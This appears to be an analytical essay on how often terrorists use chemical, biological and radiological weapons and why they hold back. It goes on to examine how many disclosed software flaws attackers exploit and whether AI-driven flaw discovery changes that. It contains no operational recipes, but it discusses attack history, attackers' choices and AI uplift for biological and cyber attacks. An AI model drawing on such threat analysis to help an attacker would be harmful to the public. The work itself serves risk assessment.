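Few terrorists or criminals have known someone like Leonid Rink, who could give them a nerve agent that a state had already made. But many have had access to poisonous industrial chemicals, and a few have had scientists, money and years to work. Most have killed with guns and bombs instead. Their reasons for choosing those weapons matter for the argument about AI, because a helpful model would mainly remove one obstacle, the lack of technical knowledge.

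### How often these attacks happen

The most detailed public record is a database from START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced this database of 517 events from 1990 to 2017 involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. According to START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, it covers people with ideological motives and includes plots and failed attempts as well as attacks. It also includes "proto-plots", such as a group hiring a weapons scientist without any sign of a plan.

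*Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) describes an expanded version of the data that runs to 2024. Of its 593 events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, about eight a year worldwide. More than four-fifths of the attacks involved chemicals, while 28 involved biological agents. Since 2011, every biological attack in the data has used a toxin, a poison such as ricin that comes from a living thing but can't spread from person to person.

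These attacks killed at least 546 people in 35 years, or about 16 a year. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed more than five times as many in one morning. Binder thinks the real toll is probably higher, because public sources give no death count for 28 of the attacks. The number of events has mostly fallen since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten.

CBRN attacks are also a tiny part of terrorism. *Breaking taboos* (Asal, Avdan and Ackerman, 2023) reports that only 433 of the 181,691 terrorist incidents in another database, covering 1970 to 2017, used such weapons, or 0.24%. An analyst who knows only that a terrorist attack is coming should therefore strongly expect it not to involve CBRN weapons. But "CBRN" covers everything from tear gas to a nuclear bomb, and most of the attacks were crude, so the 0.24% is effectively a base rate for small poisonings and gives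 little information about attempts at mass murder.

A few groups carried out most of the attacks, which the yearly average also doesn't show. Binder finds three big surges, by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and its successor, Islamic State, from 2014 to 2017. At least 43% of all the attacks took place during an active insurgency. A base rate drawn from Iraq during a civil war would greatly exaggerate the danger from a small cell in London.

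### Which groups try

*Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (Ackerman, Bale and colleagues, 2014) covers 580 organisations that committed terrorism or fought in an armed conflict between 1998 and 2007. It counts each year a group was active as one organisation-year, so a group active for ten years counts ten times. Groups used or tried to use chemical weapons in only 0.44% of organisation-years, and a biological attempt occurred in only one organisation-year. If every group had that chemical rate, about 4% would use or try to use chemical weapons at least once in ten years. The true share is probably lower, because some groups did so repeatedly.

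Asal and colleagues studied 140 insurgent groups from 1998 to 2012. Each group had fought a government, with at least 25 battle deaths in at least one year, according to *CBRN Activity and Attacks by Insurgent Organizations* (Asal, Rethemeyer and colleagues, 2015). The 2023 study used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to test whether a group's features in one year predicted its pursuit or use of CBRN weapons in the next.

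A group with no allies that hadn't attacked a cultural site had less than a 1% chance of CBRN activity in the following year. Attacking such a site raised the chance to almost 6%, and for groups that also had more than ten allies it was nearly 50%. Groups in richer countries and bloodier conflicts were also more likely to try. Religious ideology, size, age and the number of people a group had killed made no clear difference.

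Asal and colleagues think that groups willing to blow up a world heritage site are also more willing to break the taboo on poison, partly for the publicity. This is plausible, but only eight groups in the data attacked such sites, in a total of 11 organisation-years, so a few different cases could have changed the result.

Other studies disagree about most of these predictors. START's *New study shows alliances and not religious ideology are key* describes a 2012 analysis in which larger groups were more likely to pursue CBRN weapons. Ackerman and colleagues found that deadlier groups were more likely to pursue them, and *Breaking taboos* found neither effect. *Islamic Extremism and CBRN Terrorism* contradicts both the 2012 and 2023 studies on religion. It found that Islamic ideology and acting alone were among the strongest predictors of pursuit, but it included individuals as well as groups,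 which may explain some of the difference.

Alliances are the most consistent predictor, but the studies that found this share several researchers and use overlapping data. Well-connected groups also attract more attention from spies and journalists, so their plots may simply be easier to discover.

Research on ordinary weapons helps explain why so few groups try others. *Rifling Through Terrorists' Arsenal* examined about 5,000 attacks. Terrorists used firearms in 79% of them and explosives in 39%, sometimes both. Koehler-Derrick and Milton (2017), in *Choose Your Weapon*, compared over 350 groups and found that a group's goals and size help explain its mix of firearms and explosives. A group that wants to keep order in a territory needs guns, but shooting exposes attackers to more risk than planting a bomb, so groups with few recruits tend to avoid it.

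Koehler-Derrick and Milton were not studying CBRN weapons, but their results suggest that groups choose weapons to suit their purpose and budget rather than simply choosing the deadliest one available. However, the theory didn't fit groups with transnational goals well, including al-Qaeda and Islamic State, which are among the groups that worry analysts most.

### Weapons that groups ignored, dropped or called off

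When Islamic State captured Mosul in June 2014, the city had two cancer-treatment machines containing cobalt-60, a highly radioactive metal. Western officials feared that the group would put the metal in a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The Washington Post reported in July 2017 that Iraqi forces had found the machines still in storage on a college campus, apparently untouched.

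Nobody knows why Islamic State left the cobalt-60 machines in place. It may not have known what they were, or it may have feared that taking them apart would kill its own people. Moral scruples are an unlikely explanation, since the group was using chemical weapons in the same period. Islamic State possessed the cobalt-60, but we don't know whether it could have made a weapon from it, so this is not clearly a case of unused capability.

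The Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka, give better evidence that a group can have a working weapon and stop using it. In June 1990, while besieging an army camp, they attacked it with chlorine from a nearby paper mill. The gas injured more than 60 soldiers, though some of it drifted back towards the Tigers. They fought on until 2009, but Chapman writes in *Islamic State and Al-Nusra* that they used chlorine only once.

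One explanation is that the Tigers were short of conventional weapons in 1990 and later got better ones. Another is that they depended on Tamils at home and abroad for support and money, and using gas would have embarrassed them. Both could be true. The Tigers may also have been less restrained than this suggests, because Binder counts nine CBRN attacks in Sri Lanka since 1990, although the Tigers did not necessarily carry out all of them.

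Al-Qaeda in Iraq began adding chlorine to truck bombs in late 2006 and had stopped by mid-2007. The gas made hundreds of people ill, but the explosions seem to have caused most of the deaths. Meanwhile, American forces were raiding the bomb-makers, chlorine suppliers were guarding their stocks more closely, and many Sunni Arabs in western Iraq were turning against the group. Because these pressures overlapped, we can't tell from the end of the campaign which one mattered most.

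The halt was also temporary. Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, began using chemical weapons in 2014, and Chapman cites a count of 71 uses by June 2017. CTC's *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* reports that the group assembled at least one team of specialists, including foreigners and veterans of earlier Iraqi programmes, who worked in laboratories hidden in residential parts of Mosul. Most of the attacks used chlorine or weak mustard gas, and few people died. An analyst would have been wrong to treat the lull in chemical attacks after 2007 as proof that the group had rejected chemical weapons.

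The most famous case of a group calling off an attack has the weakest evidence. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind wrote that al-Qaeda had planned to release cyanide gas in the New York subway in 2003, and that its deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, cancelled the plan weeks before the attack was due. Suskind relied largely on unnamed officials and an informant inside al-Qaeda. George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time, later gave a similar account in his memoir, saying that Zawahiri wanted "something better".

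But Tenet was probably drawing on the same intelligence, so his memoir adds little independent support. No court has tested the story, and the public has never learned who the attackers were. Even if it is true, Zawahiri may have cancelled the plot because he was holding out for a deadlier attack, which would make his restraint very temporary.

### Attackers who went ahead

Aum Shinrikyo had nearly everything people imagine a terrorist group would need. According to the Combating Terrorism Center (CTC) at West Point, the cult had tens of thousands of followers and access to hundreds of millions of dollars, and it deliberately recruited talented young people. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted mass death. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members, some of them on death row, for a study first published in 2011 by the Center for a New American Security.

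Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed. The group tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax several times in the early 1990s and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody. The anthrax was probably a harmless strain meant for vaccines. The group's chemists were much more successful with sarin, a nerve agent. Its sarin attacks killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and thousands more needed medical attention.

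Aum fully intended to kill, so its small death toll can't be due to restraint. It was due partly to bad science and partly to luck. In January 1995, after a newspaper reported traces of sarin near the cult's compound, members destroyed most of their stock and then had to make the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry. Danzig and colleagues concluded that the chemical programme was more capable than the attack suggested. The death toll depended partly on when the newspaper report appeared, which weakens it as evidence that chemical terrorism is nearly harmless.

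In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent about two decades working on anthrax for the US Army. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the spores came from.

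If the FBI was right, Ivins had an unused capability for years before he became an attacker. Testing his skill would have revealed little, because his job required that skill. Information about his state of mind would have been more useful, and his colleagues and doctors were better placed to notice it. Ackerman and colleagues later ranked the likeliest biological attackers and put disgruntled scientists and technicians first, ahead of al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Binder finds that sophisticated biological attacks or plots are extremely rare and come only from criminals with inside access.

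### Competing explanations for restraint

Researchers have offered at least six explanations for why these attacks are rare. The explanations lead to different predictions, so the cases can help distinguish between them.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Guns and bombs are cheaper and more familiar | Groups abandon CBRN plots for ordinary ones | At least 12 of 32 abandoned plots led to a conventional plot |
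| Groups fear losing supporters | Isolated cults attack, while groups that need the public hold back | Fits Aum and perhaps the Tigers, but not Islamic State |
| Members have moral limits | Some refuse even when an attack would work | Hard to observe, and clearly absent in Aum's leaders |
| Organisations are cautious | Leaders and state sponsors veto risky plans | The subway story, if true, and weak signs that sponsored groups use these weapons less |
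| The weapons are hard to make | Many groups try and fail, especially with germs | Aum's biological programme |
| Police and armies stop the attacks | Many foiled plots, and more attacks where the state is weak | Islamic State's chemical attacks from territory it controlled |

The difficulty of making the weapons doesn't fully explain why terrorists rarely use them. Ackerman and colleagues think almost any reasonably professional terrorist group could carry out a crude chemical attack if it really wanted to. Yet such attacks are rare, and so are attacks on chemical plants, which would need only ordinary explosives. The researchers take this as a sign that most violent groups are less interested in mass destruction than many analysts assume, and they say people should be very sceptical of threat assessments based only on technical capability.

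There are three main explanations for terrorist groups' lack of interest in chemical and biological weapons. Most groups worry about losing sympathisers or sponsors, and ordinary explosives usually do more damage than a crude chemical attack. Terrorists also fear poison and disease, like other people. Even a suicide bomber, who expects to die instantly, may be unwilling to die slowly of an infection.

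The abandoned plots best fit the argument about familiar weapons, but they also show that giving up a chemical plot need not mean losing interest in chemical weapons. Binder describes a cell in Sydney in 2017 that dropped a plan for a chemical attack, tried and failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and then went back to chemicals before police arrested its members. The plotters seem to have been looking for any method that would work.

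Joel Busher, Donald Holbrook and Graham Macklin studied restraint more generally in *The Internal Brakes on Violent Escalation* (2019). They examined jihadist groups, the British far right in the 1990s and the British animal liberation movement, and asked why members so often did less than they could have. They found five kinds of brake:

- Members decide that less violence would work as well or better.
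- They think some kinds of violence are wrong.
- They see themselves as people who don't do such things.
- They come to see their opponents as less uniformly hostile.
- The organisation develops in ways that favour restraint, for example by acquiring interests that an outrage would put at risk.

This list of mechanisms doesn't show how often each one works, and it draws mostly on groups that never considered weapons of mass destruction. But it undermines the idea that only outside forces hold extremists back. Activists who make sure a laboratory is empty before burning it down, for example, have the means to kill but have chosen not to.

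The sociologist Charles Kurzman makes a similar point about individuals in *The Missing Martyrs* (2011). In 2006 a man drove a hired car into a crowd of students in North Carolina, injuring nine, and said he was avenging the deaths of Muslims. Kurzman asks why such attacks were so rare, given that almost anyone can get a car. He estimated that global jihadist groups had recruited fewer than 1 in 100,000 Muslims since 2001. His explanation is that most Muslims reject the killing of civilians, and that even many radicals care more about local causes.

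A car attack like the one in Kurzman's example takes no special knowledge, so ignorance can't explain why such attacks were rare. They became much more common a few years later. In July 2016 a man with a lorry killed 86 people in Nice, and attackers in Berlin, London and Barcelona soon copied the method. Islamic State had encouraged such attacks, and others could see from each one what a vehicle could do. The means were the same as in 2006, so a low rate of use can rise quickly without any new technology.

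*Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) makes the strongest case for the last explanation in the table. Al-Qaeda set up laboratories in Afghanistan before 2001, recruited trained scientists and sought nuclear material. Harmouch argues that it never carried out a successful WMD attack on the United States because American and allied forces destroyed the laboratories, killed or captured the specialists and broke up the plots. She quotes Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who gives most of the credit to his own agency and the National Security Agency.

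Harmouch also cites evidence that the intent is still there. Saif al-Adel, al-Qaeda's de facto leader, wrote in 2023 that possessing such weapons was essential, although their use would depend on what the enemy did. That sounds more like a government's reason for wanting a deterrent than a plan for an attack. She thinks new sanctuaries in Afghanistan and Africa, weaker intelligence and cheaper biotechnology have removed much of what once held the group back.

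Harmouch is right that if a group doesn't use a weapon while under heavy pressure, that is poor evidence of what it would do without the pressure. Islamic State's record supports her, since it often attacked with chemicals when it held territory. But she runs a security consultancy and Morell was defending his own service, so both have reasons to stress the importance of counterterrorism. She also assumes that al-Qaeda already had the technical capability. Its laboratories may have been years from producing a usable weapon, and Aum got poor results with far more money.

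If she is right that pressure was the main obstacle, attacks should become more common as it weakens. The Taliban retook Afghanistan in August 2021, and since that year every attack in Binder's data has taken place in Ukraine or Russia. The data end in mid-2024, so this is only about three years of evidence, and a careful group might spend that long preparing.

Al-Qaeda's early interest also shows how warnings can spread an idea. In a 1999 memo that a reporter found on a computer in Kabul, Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda became aware of biological weapons only after its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The Soviet germ scientists were similarly encouraged by their suspicions about America.

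### What better know-how would change

The best explanation for why terrorist groups have rarely used these weapons seems to depend on the weapon. Know-how was rarely the obstacle to using crude chemicals, so an AI model that supplied it would probably make little difference. It may matter a great deal for germs that could kill thousands, but hardly any groups have tried to use them, so the record can't show what would happen if the know-how became easy to get.

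Ackerman and colleagues listed people and groups that had pursued chemical or biological weapons since the start of the twentieth century, which gives a rough idea of how much depends on the number who try. Among the better-documented cases, 87 of the 126 that pursued chemical weapons used them (69%), but only 11 of the 44 that pursued biological weapons did (25%).

If AI had made biological weapons as easy to use as chemical ones for those 44 perpetrators, about 30 of them would have used biological weapons, rather than 11. That is nearly three times as many, a serious increase, but still a small number for more than a century. The calculation leaves out people who never tried because they thought it was hopeless, and the total could be much higher if easier methods tempted them too. It also treats every use as equal, although a model that turned a crude poisoner into a competent germ scientist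 would matter far more than one that produced another crude poisoner.

The 69% figure needs caution because, as Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge, newspapers are more likely to report a successful attack than a plan that someone quietly gave up. The true success rates are therefore probably lower, and the number of people who tried is probably higher.

### What forecasters expected

After the Tokyo attack, many analysts saw mass-casualty attacks as "both inevitable and imminent", according to the Counter Extremism Project's *CBRN Terrorism*. They had noticed that some newer groups wanted to kill more people, and that the collapse of the Soviet Union might have put dangerous materials and expertise within reach. Both observations were reasonable, but the analysts didn't show that the groups that wanted to carry out such attacks would be able to.

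In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar surveyed 85 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security to quantify these fears. On average, they estimated a 29% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The average was 33% for a major biological attack, about 30% for a chemical one and 40% for a radiological one. Lugar's report estimated the combined risk at up to 70%.

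By mid-2015 nobody had set off a nuclear weapon or a dirty bomb in a city, and no biological attack had caused mass casualties. Whether the chemical forecast came true depends on whether attacks by states count. The Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus in August 2013. That was a major chemical attack, but a state carried it out during a civil war, and the survey is mostly remembered as a warning about terrorists.

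If we leave Syria out, the survey looks too pessimistic. A decade without an attack was three times as likely according to someone who gave a 10% chance of an attack (and so 90% of none) as according to someone who gave a 70% chance (and so 30% of none). This is evidence for the lower estimate, but it isn't conclusive. The 2008 panel that told Congress a biological attack was likely by 2013 also overestimated the risk, which makes a general tendency to exaggerate more plausible. But the two groups shared many assumptions, so their errors aren't independent.

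Lugar's respondents at least gave dates and probabilities. Harmouch writes that "the technological threshold for CBRN use is collapsing" but doesn't say how likely an attack is, or by when. Dass, who has studied the programmes of al-Qaeda and Islamic State, expects mainly small, local attacks with crude materials by lone actors or independent cells. This forecast is easier to test than Harmouch's claim and closer to what has happened so far.

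### Missing plots and rare attackers

All of these numbers come from public sources, and governments don't publish everything they know. Police may keep a foiled plot secret to protect an informant, so the numbers may understate intent. A group that discussed poison for an evening and chose a bomb would leave no trace, so the numbers would miss both its interest in poison and its decision not to use it.

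Other errors inflate the record. Binder notes that the Chinese government reported 22 events by a single group in 1998, nearly all the events it reported in 35 years. Governments can also blame rebels for poisonings without much evidence. The United States accounts for 21% of the events, probably in part because its courts are unusually open.

Researchers disagree even about well-known campaigns. Chapman cites a count of 71 chemical attacks by Islamic State in three years, while Binder counts only 51 CBRN attacks in Iraq and Syria by all non-state groups since 1990. Some of the gap must come from different standards of proof. Ackerman and colleagues attribute about 6,000 injuries to Aum alone, slightly more than the minimum Binder gives for all groups combined.

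Still, the gaps in the record would have to be enormous for these weapons to be common. Binder's data include 309 plots and other events that never reached an attack. If governments had hidden another 309, the total would rise from 17 events a year to about 26. Over a similar period, the world had several thousand terrorist attacks a year.

A better objection is that the threat comes from a few exceptional groups, not the average one. Danzig and colleagues compared the danger from groups like Aum to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but a few are loaded. If one group in 500 is both willing and able to kill on a huge scale, an accurate study of the other 499 will be mostly useless for estimating the danger.

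Sixteen deaths a year is not a stable estimate of what to expect, even if eight attacks a year is a fair description of the past, because one attack that killed 5,000 people would raise the total deaths since 1990 about tenfold. The hijackers of 2001 used knives and aeroplanes in an attack that most forecasts based on earlier attacks would have missed.

Ackerman and colleagues accept that new technology could matter for the small group of people who really want these weapons. They also think the restraints may be weakening, because some newer groups care less about public opinion and scientific education may reduce the fear of handling germs. They wrote this in 2014, and Islamic State's chemical campaign began that summer. But the number of attacks fell again after 2017, so the past decade doesn't show that the restraints are steadily weakening.

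Many attackers don't belong to groups. Lone actors made up 57% of the better-documented perpetrators that Ackerman and colleagues studied, and they have no supporters to lose. Many are ordinary criminals, whom most terrorism databases leave out. Binder found 12 individuals who each killed at least five people with CBRN materials, killing 203 in total. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one was known to have an advanced education. A threat model built around al-Qaeda, or one limited to talented scientists, would have left these people out.

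## How many disclosed software flaws are exploited

Terrorists use chemical and biological weapons so rarely that one active group can change the whole record. There is far more data on computer crime. Researchers disclose tens of thousands of software flaws every year, each a possible way into a computer, and security companies track which ones attackers use. By the end of 2025, attackers had used about 1 in 100 of the flaws catalogued that year.

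### From flaw to attack

A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed software vulnerabilities. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how a flaw gets an entry. A researcher usually reports the flaw to the company that makes the software, and often gives it 90 days to prepare a fix. An organisation authorised to issue CVEs reserves a CVE number and publishes the entry when the flaw becomes public, usually along with the fix. Microsoft, Google and other large companies issue numbers for their own products. If a company ignores a report, the researcher can get a number from an independent issuer.

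An unpatched flaw is only an opportunity. To use it, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something, such as run programs on someone else's machine. Researchers often publish exploit code as a demonstration, and anyone can copy it. Working exploit code is much closer to a capability than the flaw alone, but the attacker still has to find a computer with the flaw, get past its other defences and use what is inside.

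A flaw is exploited when someone uses it to attack computers without their owners' consent. Security companies detect exploitation by investigating break-ins and running honeypots, decoy computers that record attacks. Catalogues then list the flaw as a known exploited vulnerability. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, runs the best-known catalogue. A flaw that attackers were already using when it became public is called a zero-day.

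The dates in these records may not show when exploitation began. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, traced the earliest evidence of exploitation for 3,756 flaws. Only 875 of the dates came from direct observation by a honeypot or similar sensor. Another 2,401 were the dates on which a catalogue listed the flaw, which could be years after the first attack.

In their first attempt, 40% of the dates were wrong for a more basic reason. One data feed had labelled the publication of exploit code as exploitation more than 2,000 times, though publication shows only that somebody could exploit the flaw. Correcting this cut the number of exploited flaws from 5,620 to 3,574, and the number that attackers had apparently used before disclosure from 458 to 86.

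### The rate for flaws and the rate for exploit code

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploits, has published some of the most detailed figures. Condon, Baines and Black (2026), in *2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report*, counted how many flaws with 2025 CVE numbers had reached each stage by the end of that year:

| Stage | Flaws | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Had a 2025 CVE number | 40,085 | 100% |
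| Had public exploit code or details | 10,480 | 26% |
| Attackers had used it | 422 | 1.1% |
| Named ransomware groups had used it | 39 | 0.1% |

Attackers exploited at most about 4% of the flaws with public exploit code (422 of 10,480), a figure that assumes every exploited flaw had such code. The true share is lower, because a third of the flaws that ransomware groups used had no known public exploit. Those groups had apparently written their own exploits and kept them private. Public code was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for an attack.

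The 4% figure also depends on what counts as exploit code. Mosk searched four collections of published exploits and found code for only about 4.5% of flaws from January 2024 to March 2026, compared with VulnCheck's 26%. VulnCheck's broader count includes a lot of poor material. Bettini (2026), in *VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report Separates Real-World Exploitation Activity from Theoretical Vulnerability Risk*, says that AI-generated code accounted for much of the growth in exploits in 2025 and that some of it didn't work, which means it gave attackers no capability.

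*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), also written for VulnCheck, reports that the company added 495 flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of new CVEs grew by 45% over the same period, so the ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

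This ratio does not measure the chance that attackers will use a new flaw, because its numerator and denominator count different sets of flaws. Of the 495 exploited flaws, 148 had been public for more than a year. Similarly, some flaws published in early 2026 will not have their first known attack until 2027 or later.

### Why estimates run from under 1% to 6%

Other studies cover longer periods. Root Evidence (2026), a security start-up, studied flaws published since 2018. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024) covers every CVE up to May 2024. Cyentia developed the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates daily how likely each CVE is to be exploited in the next 30 days.

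| Study | Flaws covered | Exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | About 418,000, all years to November 2026 | 3,690 | 0.9% |
| Condon and colleagues | 40,085 with 2025 numbers, to the end of 2025 | 422 | 1.1% |
| Root Evidence | 253,912, from 2018 to July 2026 | 3,769 | 1.5% |
| Mosk | 103,229, from January 2024 to March 2026, followed to October 2026 | 1,624 | 1.6% |
| Cyentia Institute | 237,687, all years to May 2024 | 13,807 | 5.8% |

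*Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (2019), by Roytman and Jacobs, who both also worked on EPSS, supports the high figure with an earlier estimate of 5.5%. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites an intermediate estimate from Kenna Security of 2.6% for 2019.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different lengths of time. Cyentia found that about 30% of exploited flaws had their first known attack more than a year after publication, so any count made at the end of the first year will be too low. But time can't explain most of the difference, because Root Evidence covered more than eight years and still found 1.5%.

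The standard of evidence seems to matter more. Cyentia counted a flaw as exploited if its partners' sensors had ever detected an attempt to use it, and those partners included large network-security companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. The lower estimates rely mostly on catalogues, which list a flaw after someone reports an attack. A failed attempt on a patched computer can count in Cyentia's data even if nobody reports it.

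Catalogues also disagree. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026*, the company added 884 flaws to its catalogue in 2025, while CISA added 245 to its own. When Cyentia checked the 1,117 flaws then on CISA's list, its partners' sensors had detected attacks on only 705 of them, or 63%. If the sensors missed the same share of all exploited flaws, the true total would be about 22,000, or 9% of all CVEs. That estimate is probably too high, because CISA concentrates on threats to government networks, and sensors spread across the internet may be bad at catching attacks on a few chosen targets. The missed attacks still suggest that the true share could be higher than 6%.

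Most of this data belongs to companies that sell security products. VulnCheck benefits if customers believe that few flaws matter and that they need help identifying them, while other companies benefit if customers believe that attackers are getting faster. VulnCheck also issues CVE numbers and published the entries for 81 of the 884 flaws it added in 2025, so it influences both the number of flaws disclosed and the number counted as exploited. Garrity links much of the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to security companies that began issuing many more CVEs for WordPress plugins, which are add-ons for popular website software. Attackers may have been using similar flaws for years before those flaws received CVE numbers. Mosk is an academic with nothing to sell, but his exploitation dates come from CISA and VulnCheck.

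### Why attackers leave so much unused

Cormac Herley, the Microsoft researcher who criticised unfalsifiable security claims, wrote an earlier paper with Dinei Florêncio called *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* It argues that most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though most have weak security, because a criminal who attacks people in bulk has to make money on average. For example, some people use their dog's name as a bank password, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the few accounts they opened would be worth.

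An attack is profitable only if s × g > c, where s is the share of targets on which it works, g is the gain from each success and c is the cost per target. If an attack works on 1 target in 1,000 and earns $500 each time, the criminal must spend less than 50 cents per target to make a profit. An attack that is easy to carry out against one person can therefore still lose money overall.

Luca Allodi, Fabio Massacci and Julian Williams applied similar reasoning to software flaws. In their model of the "work-averse" attacker, developing a new exploit takes a lot of work up front, so an attacker keeps using an old one for as long as it works. The model predicts that mass attackers will mostly use one flaw per version of a program, choose flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. The researchers found all three patterns in a large set of recorded attacks.

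About 38% of the exploitation attempts Cyentia recorded targeted flaws that had been public for more than ten years, and only 6% targeted flaws less than a year old. Old exploits keep working because people don't install the fixes. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that organisations fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, and that the median time to install a fix rose from 32 to 43 days in a year.

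The severity of a flaw is a poor guide to whether attackers will exploit it. Allodi and Massacci found in an earlier study that fixing flaws solely because of their high severity scores reduced risk little more than fixing flaws at random. The scores did slightly better in Cyentia's analysis. An organisation that fixed everything scored 7 or above out of 10 would deal with 63% of the exploited flaws, but about nine in ten of its fixes would go to flaws nobody had been seen attacking. A severity score describes how much damage a flaw could do, so using it to predict attacks infers intent from capability.

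Some attackers do pay for new exploits when the reward is large enough. More than half of the 2025 flaws that ransomware groups used were discovered because criminals were already exploiting them. Others get new exploits almost for free. React2Shell, a flaw in widely used software for building websites, became public in December 2025. Many websites were vulnerable by default, and the attack was easy to copy. Researchers published 236 working exploits in about four weeks, and state-backed groups, ransomware criminals and operators of hijacked-device networks all used the flaw. By late January, VulnCheck's decoys had recorded more than 26,000 attempts to exploit it.

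### Why a low rate per flaw doesn't mean low risk

Suppose a company has 200 unpatched flaws, each with a 1% chance that attackers will exploit it in the next year. If the flaws are independent, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Published rates count a flaw as exploited if attackers used it against anybody, anywhere. If a company has 200 flaws and each independently has a 1% chance of being exploited in this sense, the chance that attackers will use at least one of them against someone is about 87%, just as a small risk per person becomes large across millions of people. The chance that this company will be attacked is much lower if attackers use each flaw against few organisations. Cyentia found that half of all exploited flaws were used against no more than 0.02% of the organisations it could observe, and fewer than 5% were used against more than a tenth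 of them. If attackers used each exploited flaw against 1 organisation in 100, the chance of this company being attacked through any of its 200 flaws would be about 2%.

It is also doubtful that flaws are exploited independently, since the same criminals can target several flaws in one product at the same time. If the 200 flaws formed 20 groups of ten, and attackers used either all or none of the flaws in a group, the chance of at least one exploited flaw would fall to 18%. Conversely, Allodi and Massacci's work suggests that an attacker who needs only one way into each product will spread exploitation across products, which makes it more likely that a company has at least one exploited flaw.

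Real flaws also don't all have the same 1% chance of being exploited. Suppose ten of the 200 face the internet and have an 18% chance each, while the other 190 have a 0.1% chance each. The average is still about 1%, and the chance that at least one is exploited is 89%, but fixing just those ten would cut it to 17%. An average rate is therefore a bad reason either to ignore flaws or to treat them all as urgent.

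The few flaws that attackers do use cause a lot of harm. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of the data breaches in its latest annual study began with an exploited flaw. That made exploitation the most common way in, ahead of stolen passwords, for the first time in the study's 19 years. This is consistent with the 1% figure, which is a share of flaws rather than breaches, because a single flaw can lead to thousands of breaches.

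The 31% comes from the cases that Verizon and its partners learned about. Rapid7 (2026), by contrast, attributes 43.9% of the incidents it investigated in 2025 to accounts without multi-factor authentication.

### Has AI changed the rate or the speed?

AI could affect exploitation by finding more flaws and by making exploits easier to write. So far, there is no sign that AI has raised the share of flaws that attackers use. Garrity collected 1,061 flaws that people had discovered with AI's help and found confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as for flaws in general. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.7% to 2.2%. Most of these flaws are recent, so the share will probably rise.

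A more serious limitation is that the sample includes only reported flaws, and a criminal who finds a flaw with AI has good reason to keep it secret. Such a flaw would normally show up later as a zero-day, but the share of newly exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication shows no rising trend. It was 23.6% in 2024, 29% in 2025 and 23.4% in the first half of 2026.

Mosk studied what happens when AI finds many more software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, let them use the model to defend their own and open-source software. Anthropic's rules barred Chinese companies, so Mosk compared the American and Chinese companies before and after the programme began.

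The companies with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese ones. To estimate the effect on attacks, Mosk mainly compared them with 26 large companies outside China that didn't yet have the model. The number of flaws in the Glasswing companies' products that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month, but public exploit code grew by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. The extra flaws had about the same predicted chance of exploitation under EPSS as earlier ones. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding flaws. His estimates can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise.

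Garrity is more dismissive of Project Glasswing. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings, but he could trace only 126 published CVEs to them, with one confirmed exploitation. He concludes that the impact of AI discovery so far is "real but modest" and that people have overhyped it. "Real but modest" is a fair description of the recorded attacks. But outsiders can't exploit a flaw they have never heard of, so the thousands of unpublished findings aren't evidence of how often attackers would use them. One exploitation among 126 flaws could also reflect a true rate as high as 4%.

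Several reports suggest that attackers are exploiting flaws sooner after disclosure. VulnCheck's median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Rapid7 reports that the median time for a flaw to reach CISA's list fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5 in 2025. It also reports that the number of newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146 over the same period. Verizon says AI is helping attackers cut the time they need from months to hours.

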